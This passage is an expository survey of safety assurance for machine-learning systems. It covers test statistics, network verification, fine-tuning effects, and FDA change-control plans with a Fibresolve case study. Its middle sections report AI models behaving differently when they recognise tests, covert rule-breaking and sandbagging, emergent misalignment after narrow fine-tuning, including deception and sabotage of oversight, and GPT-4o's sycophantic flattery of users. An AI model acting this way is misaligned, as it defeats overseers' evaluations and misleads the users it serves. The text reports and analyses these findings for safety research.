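Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which serves as the human rate, p. Suppose the maker aims for a rate, ε, a hundred times lower, and its work before road testing justifies 90% confidence that it has met this goal. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the car's rate is exactly ε and a 10% chance that it is barely above p, where it is hardest to tell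 from an acceptable rate.

The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(n(p − ε)). Setting that factor equal to 19/9 gives

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

With only 10% initial confidence the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same formula gives 476 million.

| Method | Confidence in the maker's goal before road tests | Miles needed without a death |
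|---|---|---|
| 3/n | Not used | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 90% | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 10% | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required road testing to a quarter. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the method with gradual deployment. In their example, a maker first seeks confidence in 100,000 hours of operation, enough for a small fleet's first year. With strong prior assurance, 10,000 hours of testing can provide that confidence. Each year without failures then supports a larger fleet the next year.

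The approach cannot support a claim stricter than the maker's original goal, however many miles are driven without failure, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates. It also requires more miles once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after 43 deaths, a maker would need 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, whereas the classical method they use for comparison would require 5 billion.

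Most of the reduction in road testing comes from the initial 90% confidence, so that figure needs a good justification. Had the assessor started at 95%, the formula would require no road testing. For a self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues would base the confidence largely on a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a stop. This subsystem may not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. There is less basis for confidence in a network on its own. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper on the same method, notes that software for self-driving cars can't be expected to be free of faults, since it relies on imperfect learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that conservative Bayesian inference may not apply to systems with such components. Starting at 90% would be hard to justify for a general-purpose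 chatbot, because its developer has no comparable argument that dangerous faults are absent.

All these results assume a fixed system. The 3/n limit requires the same p on every trial, and Butler and Finelli warn that if p changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment. Repairs change the system too, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix could make software worse by any amount. The only way to rule this out, they argue, seems to be another long run without failures. Freezing a model's weights helps keep the system fixed, but only if the prompts, tools and other software around the model also stay the same.

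Zhao and colleagues calculated how many clean miles version B needs when it replaces version A, which has driven 69 million. If assessors are certain that B is no worse, A's miles count in full and B needs none of its own. If they are 99% sure, B needs about 19 million. If they are 80% sure, B needs about 170 million, more than A did, because assessors began A's testing with strong confidence in its design but have only the comparison with A to go on for B.

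### What a proof about a network covers

Tests check a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range. To formally verify a neural network, engineers write a precise statement of the form "for every input in this region, the output lies in that region" and try to prove it or find a counterexample.

A very small version of the trained altitude alert shows how this works. Its only input, x, is the gap to the selected altitude in hundreds of feet. It has two internal units, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

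a = max(0, x − 2)

b = max(0, x − 7)

score = 3 − a + b

The tone sounds when the score is above zero, which happens when the gap is below 500 feet. The property to prove is that the tone stays silent for every gap from 700 to 1,000 feet.

A verifier can calculate bounds on the network's score for the whole range of inputs at once. For x between 7 and 10, a lies between 5 and 8, and b between 0 and 3. Using the smallest a and the largest b gives an upper bound of 3 − 5 + 3 = 1. This is above zero, so the attempt is inconclusive. The bound is too loose because a is smallest only at 700 feet, while b is largest only at 1,000 feet.

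The verifier can then split the range at 850 feet. In the lower half, a is at least 5 and b is at most 1.5, so the score is at most −0.5. In the upper half, a is at least 6.5 and b is at most 3, so the score is again at most −0.5. Together, these bounds prove the property for every gap in the range, including the fractions of a foot that no test would cover.

Real verifiers use tighter bounds, but many also split the problem into cases according to whether each undecided unit is at zero or above it. A network with 100 undecided units has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a verifier has to rule out most of them without checking them individually. This is the main reason large networks are difficult to verify.

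The annual VNN-COMP competition gives an idea of the scale researchers have reached. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) defines each problem as a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Usually nobody knows the right answers in advance, so when tools disagree, any tool that claims a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it.

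The networks in the 2025 VNN-COMP competition ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, which the organisers asked the tools to verify against changes ranging from a single pixel to small shifts in all 150,528 input values. Its inclusion in the competition does not show that they succeeded. Collision-avoidance networks in the same competition had 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, used networks of two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The proposers had shrunk these networks because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

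Language models are hard to verify partly because they have billions of parameters. A verifier also needs a formal property, and expressing "the answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon" as a range of numbers is at least as hard as describing the hummingbird in a photograph that way.

### From a proved property to a safe system

The small proof above covers silence between 700 and 1,000 feet. It doesn't show that the tone sounds in time at 500, that the altitude reading is right or that the pilot can hear the tone. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that the description may differ from the real thing. They also noted that proofs can contain errors, though they expected better techniques to reduce that risk.

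One of the competition's benchmarks involves a controller that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. Nobody can specify every image a camera might take of a taxiway, so the benchmark uses a second network to generate images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers every image this network can generate when those numbers are within the stated ranges. If real fog or a wet surface looks different from anything the network generates, the proof doesn't apply.

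A controller's outputs also affect its next inputs. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe VNN-COMP as focusing on "open-loop" properties, which concern a network's response to given inputs. Their competition category covers the closed loop, in which a network repeatedly steers a physical system and small errors can build up. The aircraft may drift off the taxiway even if every steering command stays within its limits.

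Engineers can connect proofs to the wider system by dividing it into parts. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this and applies it to automatic emergency braking. The car in the example estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera that uses machine learning, and takes the middle of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees the same in clear air. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so engineers can prove that the middle one is accurate whatever the camera reports, without knowing anything about the camera's network.

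They can then use their simulated tests for the remaining conditions, such as rain or a narrow vehicle ahead. Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. The result still depends on the sensor makers' guarantees being true and on the simulator resembling real roads. Engineers can only test a learned part that lacks reliable partners or clear interfaces.

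### When the test inputs differ from use

Test results may not hold in use because the inputs can differ from those tested. According to the National Academies, the training data may cover some of the intended conditions poorly, simulated data may differ from reality, and rare cases may become common. For example, a system trained on data from a university hospital's patients may make more errors at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.

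A good test result may no longer hold if the mix of prompts changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 medical questions and never on anything else. If medical questions make up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000, and a test of 100,000 prompts has a fair chance of finding no failures. If the developer then sells the model to clinics and the share of medical questions rises to 20%, the failure rate becomes 20 times as high. Developers can watch for such shifts after release, but the original test result doesn't reveal them.

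Tests may also provide less information than the same number of independent trials. If a developer writes 1,000 prompts and produces 100 variations of each, the variations of a prompt may tend to pass or fail together. If they always do, the 100,000 results provide only as much information as 1,000 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to 3 in 1,000, which would allow 3 million failures a day at a billion prompts a day.

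The same problem affects the components that check a self-driving car's decisions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Successive decisions on the same stretch of road are related, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation. It may also be unclear whether a decision was correct. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

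Salako and Muhammad also found that a log recording only how many times the monitor failed can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. Their example of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers, but such a log would record only four failures. A language model's developer has the same reason to count needless refusals and dangerous answers separately.

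### When a model recognises the test

Test prompts often look artificial, so a language model, unlike the altitude alert, may detect that it is being tested and respond differently than it would in real use. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness."

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise tests is to show it transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper that used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or that it affects their behaviour.

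Researchers therefore also check whether a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. They can increase or reduce the model's awareness of being tested to see whether its behaviour changes.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, across 26 evaluations. Training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against such behaviour cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part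 of the improvement, so 0.4% is a poor estimate of the rate in real use.

Developers have since reported the problem in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that Apollo had seen so much of this in early testing that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

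Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour increased, but Anthropic still considered the model's overall improvement over its predecessors to be real. Apollo was more cautious about Opus 4.6, because good behaviour is weak evidence if the model might be responding to the test itself. Anthropic's experiment is useful evidence, but it depends on having found the right internal activity and suppressed it without disturbing much else. Counting a model's remarks about being tested is also limited, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, or mention the possibility and behave no differently.

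The 3/n limit shows what is at stake. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises a fraction r of them. Only the other tests carry information about its behaviour in use, so the limit becomes

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of 100,000 test prompts as tests, a result with no failures is only as informative as one from 10,000 prompts, and the upper limit on failures at a billion real prompts a day rises from 30,000 to 300,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no upper limit. Developers can reduce this problem by drawing test prompts from real conversations, which are harder to distinguish from actual use, but they still need to estimate the share the model recognises to interpret the result.

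## What fine-tuning does to earlier safety evidence

Developers often fine-tune a released model to improve it or adapt it to a new task. When they change handwritten software, impact analysis lets them keep some of the earlier safety evidence. To do the same for a fine-tuned model, they would need to know which behaviours the new training could have changed.

### One training step on the altitude alert

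The tiny altitude-alert network from the discussion of proofs shows why this is difficult. Its last line was

score = 3 − a + b

where a = max(0, x − 2), b = max(0, x − 7), and x is the gap to the selected altitude in hundreds of feet. The tone sounds when the score is above zero, which happens below 500 feet. From 700 feet upwards a and b rise at the same rate and cancel out, so the score stays at −2.

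Suppose the maker wants an earlier tone and fine-tunes the network on one example, a gap of 550 feet at which the tone should sound. The score there is −0.5, so training has to raise it. To keep the arithmetic short, let training adjust only the last line. That line has three weights: the 3 and the multipliers of a and b, which are both 1. Each weight moves in proportion to its influence on the score for this example. At 550 feet, a is 3.5 and b is 0, so the multiplier of a moves 3.5 times as far as the 3 does, and the multiplier of b doesn't move. With a step size of 0.04, the line becomes

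score = 3.04 − 0.86a + b

The score at 550 feet is now 0.03 and the tone sounds, as the maker wanted. The property proved earlier, silence from 700 to 1,000 feet, still holds. But a and b no longer cancel out, so above 700 feet the score now rises by 0.14 for every 100 feet and passes zero at 1,600. The tone would sound as soon as a pilot selected an altitude more than 1,600 feet away.

The training example did not involve gaps of that size. But the multiplier of a affects the score at every gap above 200 feet, and training reduces the error only on the examples in the new data. An engineer can find the fault by hand in a model with three weights, but a language model has billions, and the same weights may contribute to its programming, its medical advice and its refusals. An impact analyst following the usual rules would have to mark every behaviour as affected and could keep none of the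 old test results.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

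According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Nature Asia also reports the effect in other models, including Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that it comes from eight questions the original team selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

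Betley and colleagues used control conditions to narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code was not enough. When the users in the training data gave a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code, such as teaching a security class, the model did not become misaligned, even though the answers still contained insecure code. A reviewer who saw only the training answers would have struggled to predict which of the two insecure-code datasets would cause misalignment.

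OpenAI researchers soon reproduced and extended the result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set produced broad misalignment. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on matching sets of correct answers did not produce broad misalignment.

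The effect is less consistent in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model once on secure code and once on insecure code, and counted only the difference between the two, because any fine-tuning can do some harm. One of their prompts was the unfinished sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The largest model wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code and about threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code.

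The training was repeated with two random seeds, the numbers that determine its chance elements. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with just one. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored about one point lower on a ten-point scale after insecure training with the first seed, which could have been noise. With the second seed it scored about two points lower, too large a difference to be noise. A developer who repeats a fine-tuning run with the same data and settings therefore can't assume that the earlier run's test results still apply.

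Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. They saved versions of each model during training and looked for the last one without a measurable loss of alignment. In five of the seven coding runs where alignment declined, that version had already learned at least 90% of the task. Their conclusion fits their experiments with reckless medical advice less well. All 12 models trained on that advice became misaligned, and none had learned 90% of the task before its alignment measurably declined.

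"Without a measurable loss" is also a modest claim. Each model gave three answers to each of 240 prompts. Even if all 720 answers had been harmless and independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers would have been about 0.4%.

### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They compared the activity before and after fine-tuning and found that one feature, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

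One proposed explanation for why narrow fine-tuning can change a model's wider behavior is that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. If fine-tuning rewards bad answers, strengthening an unpleasant character is an easy way to produce them, and this strengthens the character's other habits too. Later work supports part of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites several studies in which different narrow tasks changed models in similar internal directions, and argues that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning starts.

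Schreiber and Goldstein lean towards a different explanation: that fine-tuning erodes alignment the model already had. In their experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more, although they concede that those models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the loss of safety training explains everything. They ran the same experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

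If the effects follow associations inside the model, engineers might be able to do an impact analysis by mapping those associations. Some early results suggest this could work. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test prompts before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. Wang and colleagues saw the dubious-character feature rise when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. An engineer could treat that rise as a warning to test further.

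The method could not yet replace the tests. Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about, after a short period of fine-tuning. They describe this as a relatively easy case and don't know how well the method would find an unfamiliar problem.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Developers do not usually train on deliberately flawed answers, but harmless data can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests adjusts the same weights as the rest of its training. If the new data contains only helpful answers to ordinary questions, losing some refusals does not increase the training error, so the training does not correct the loss. The altitude alert began sounding above 1,600 feet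 in the same way.

More recent studies still find that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every input. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments, even training on secure code reduced alignment somewhat. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, and after only five to ten training steps it began to give mildly incoherent and misaligned answers. These studies used different tests, so their results cannot be combined to estimate how much alignment is typically lost.

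How much such a loss matters depends on how the model is used. An airline that fine-tunes a model to sort fault reports into 40 categories, and blocks all other output, has little reason to care whether the model would still refuse harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes a public chatbot to sound friendlier does need to know, and it can't rely on the refusal rates the original developer published, even though the new data has nothing to do with refusals.

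### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update meant to improve GPT-4o's personality in ChatGPT made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how the update passed the company's review.

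OpenAI typically develops many small adjustments to a model's training, tests them separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model. This update included changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

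The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and appeared to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, and the A/B tests did not collect the information needed to detect it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the update.

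Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, better tests alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI also gave too little weight to a warning it already had.

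OpenAI's release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept an exact copy of that version, but a rollback also brings back the earlier version's faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the restored version also had sycophancy problems.

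OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and planned an optional trial phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

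In their safety-case templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the claim that the agreed changes are adequate from the claim that developers implement and deploy them correctly. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the April update reached users as intended. The problem was the change itself, so a check that the right version was running would not have caught it.

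### Keeping part of a safety case fixed

The most cautious response to these findings is to rebuild the safety case after every update. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) describe this as current practice, since even a small change in the data may affect a model unpredictably. But they consider it too expensive for systems that need regular retraining. They propose "transfer assurance", in which developers keep some parts of a safety case fixed and reassess others.

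The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep large parts of an existing network fixed and retrain the remaining layers. In the first of three stages, developers build the component and its safety case using AMLAS, and identify the assumptions whose failure would invalidate the case. A speech recogniser's case might assume that all its users are adults. When an assumption fails or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess how the change affects the safety case. They may be able to avoid retraining, perhaps by restricting the recogniser to adults. If not, they retrain the model and repeat only the AMLAS activities that the change affects.

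The proposal works well for evidence about data. If the developers add children's voices, they have to check the new recordings and labels, but not the old ones, which have not changed. Picardi and colleagues also suggest that developers may not need new assurance work on the frozen parts of a model. This is true only of what those parts compute, because changes elsewhere can still alter the model's behavior. In the altitude alert, the lines that calculate a and b stayed frozen, yet the tone went off above 1,600 feet. Schreiber and Goldstein trained their open models with a technique that freezes all the original weights and adds a small number of new ones, and some of them still became misaligned.

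Freezing weights can preserve evidence about behaviour if the design keeps the outputs separate. Suppose the airline adds a 41st category to its fault-report sorter. The model gives each category a score and chooses the highest. If the airline freezes everything that produces the first 40 scores and trains only the part that produces the new one, those 40 scores stay the same for any report. A report can then change category only by moving to the new one. Testers can run the old reports through both versions and examine just the ones that moved. A chatbot can't be divided like this, because the same layers produce every word it writes, and each word depends on the ones before it.

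For a chatbot that a developer has fine-tuned without changing its intended use, the evidence might divide as follows.

| Earlier evidence | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment of the wider system | Keep, and add any hazards the new behaviour could create |
| Checks on the original training data | Keep, and check the new data |
| Test prompts and marking rules | Keep, if they still represent real use |
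| The old version's test scores | Run the tests again, including those on topics missing from the new data |
| Proofs about the network's outputs | Redo |
| The old version's record in use | Count only as far as there is reason to think the new version is no worse |
| Tests of separate software that checks the outputs | Keep those that don't depend on how often the model makes mistakes |

As Zhao and colleagues' self-driving example showed, the old version's record is worth little unless assessors are nearly certain that the new version is no worse. Such certainty is hard to justify after a fine-tuning run whose side effects nobody can predict.

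Picardi and colleagues did not claim to have solved this. They wrote in 2023 that they had no strategy yet for partly assuring models that learn incrementally. They also had no guidance on when developers should collect more data, relabel what they have or restrict the claims in the safety case. (EU law has its own thresholds for when a modified model needs a new assessment.)

### What a regression suite can miss

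Developers rely mainly on a regression suite, a set of tests they rerun after each change to check that earlier behaviour has survived. These tests can reveal losses. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the main GPT-5 chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity.

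But a suite covers only the behaviours that someone has thought to test. Rerunning OpenAI's April 2025 release tests would not have measured sycophancy, because none of them tested for it. By August, OpenAI had a sycophancy test on which the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists further new evaluation sets for an October update to ChatGPT's default model. These additions improve the suite, but OpenAI added the sycophancy test only after users had encountered the problem.

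An overall score can also hide a change in the kind of failure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, models lost alignment, truthfulness or both in 15 training runs, but lost both in only five. A developer who measured only alignment would have missed eight of the 15.

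Even a perfect score on a misalignment test can be misleading. Wang and colleagues studied a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, the best possible result, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

A suite can also miss rare failures because it has a limited number of tests. A pass before the update doesn't make the suite more likely to catch a fault that the update introduced, because that fault didn't exist yet.

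Developers can also weaken a test suite by using it to choose between versions of a model. A developer who stops fine-tuning at the last point where the alignment test looks good has chosen that version partly for its score on the test. The score then probably somewhat overstates how well the version behaves, so the developer needs to test it on fresh prompts. Aviation's learning process holds back a final test set for the same reason. Such a final test takes time between training and release, which developers do not have if a model updates itself continually from live use.

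## Approving changes in advance: medical devices

A maker that has retested a changed model may still need a regulator's approval to release it, and approval can take longer than the training did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median time from application to decision for these devices was 162 days in 2024. At that pace, a maker that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had decided on the previous one.

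In December 2022, Congress allowed makers to avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with a device application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

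### A list of changes and a way to test them

Approval of the altitude alert covered one baseline. The FDA's approval of a device with a plan covers a baseline and every later version that comes from a listed change and passes the agreed tests. Most of those versions don't exist when the FDA's reviewers decide, so the reviewers have to judge the list and the tests instead. The model can still stay frozen between releases, as in aviation.

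The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts a plan should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps them. The recommendations are not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For each one, the maker states whether people or software will make it, how often, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or each hospital may get its own version. Suitable changes include retraining the model on more data of the same kind to improve its accuracy, letting it accept images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age. The maker could also retrain the model on more data from one group of the patients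 the device already serves, and then state that the device is suitable for that group.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and check each change. It covers data collection, retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and the release of the update, including what the maker will tell users. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA also recommends a table that links each change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it.

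The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol reduces the risks. The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) says that makers should compare each changed version with the unmodified device. They should also consider how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all.

The staff gave an example of a device that uses an imaging drug to highlight possible cancers in live images. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to work faster as long as its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. Retraining makes the device 20% faster and leaves its accuracy statistically equivalent, so the maker can release the new version without a new application. The maker then wants to change the dose of the drug. The plan doesn't cover this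 change, which could significantly affect safety, so the maker has to submit a new application.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

A maker cannot use a plan to change a device's intended use. For example, a plan cannot allow a maker to retrain a model approved to help diagnose one lung disease into a general screening tool, however well the new version scores. The "indications for use" describe the patients and conditions a device is for, and the FDA expects most changes to them to be too hard to judge in advance as well. It might make an exception for a change such as using the device with one more piece of equipment.

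A maker generally needs a new application to change its plan or to add a plan to a device already on the market. If a listed change fails its tests, the maker can't release the new version under the plan and will probably need a new application. If the maker departs from the plan anyway, the device may legally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could then seek to seize it. Makers can still make minor changes without an application if those changes never required one.

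The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, which it calls continuous learning. It says automatic updates add complexity, suggests that makers set boundaries on them, and advises makers to discuss their plans with the agency before applying. Boundaries work well when few things can change. For example, software might adjust a monitor's alarm threshold to each patient within a range that the maker has tested in full.

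Useful boundaries on retraining are much harder to set, because a small change to the weights can alter behaviour far from the new data, as it did in the altitude alert. The software would have to run the whole protocol on each new version before using it. It would also need correct answers for the new cases it learned from, which can take a long time to arrive. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 213 days from first assessment to final diagnosis in one group of patients with lung disease.

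### The Fibresolve update

The same paper, published in July 2026, describes how the maker of Fibresolve updated it under a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish this disease from more than 200 related ones, which sometimes requires a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised version 1 and the plan in 2024.

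The update made one planned change. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1's network with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of this information is missing, the device uses version 1 instead.

Both versions then analysed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The cohort was "locked", meaning that its membership was fixed, and neither version had trained on it. Version 2 had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, so the test had to rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points, a margin chosen in advance, in either sensitivity or specificity. Version 2 would pass if, for both measures, the lower end of the confidence interval for its score minus version 1's was above −10 points.

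| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, but it is less clear that it is better than version 1, because both intervals include zero. It detected 37 of the 83 cases and gave 26 false alarms, while version 1 detected 34 and gave 29. The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the reported percentages imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Among the 137 patients with scans of the quality the device is meant for, version 2 found 23 of 40 cases and version 1 found 22. Both versions found only 11.8% of the cases in patients whose lungs still worked nearly normally, so the added information didn't help with early disease.

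The margin was generous enough that version 2 could have missed about eight more cases than version 1, almost a quarter of those version 1 had found, and still have been within it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say they based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. That fits the figures for sensitivity, where the lower end was 31.0%, ten points below the estimate. For specificity it was only five points below, so the same reasoning would have given a margin of about −5, which version 2 would also have met. Version 2 also had to meet version 1's original minimums of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity.

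The maker reused the cohort from the main study behind version 1's authorisation. This had an advantage, because comparing two versions on the same patients removes much of the chance variation. If the maker had tested each version on a different group with 83 cases, the interval for the sensitivity difference would have run from about −11 to +19.

But reusing the cohort limits what the result can show, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a new external validation. The records come from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018, so the test provides little evidence about performance on newer scanners or today's patients. If the maker keeps choosing updates by their scores on this cohort, those scores will become too favourable, so a maker that plans several updates needs data from some new patients.

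IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve, is one of three affiliations listed for the paper's five authors. The training procedure is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. The paper's discussion also claims more than its method justifies. It says changes go ahead only when performance is "maintained or improved", but the non-inferiority test would have accepted a modest loss.

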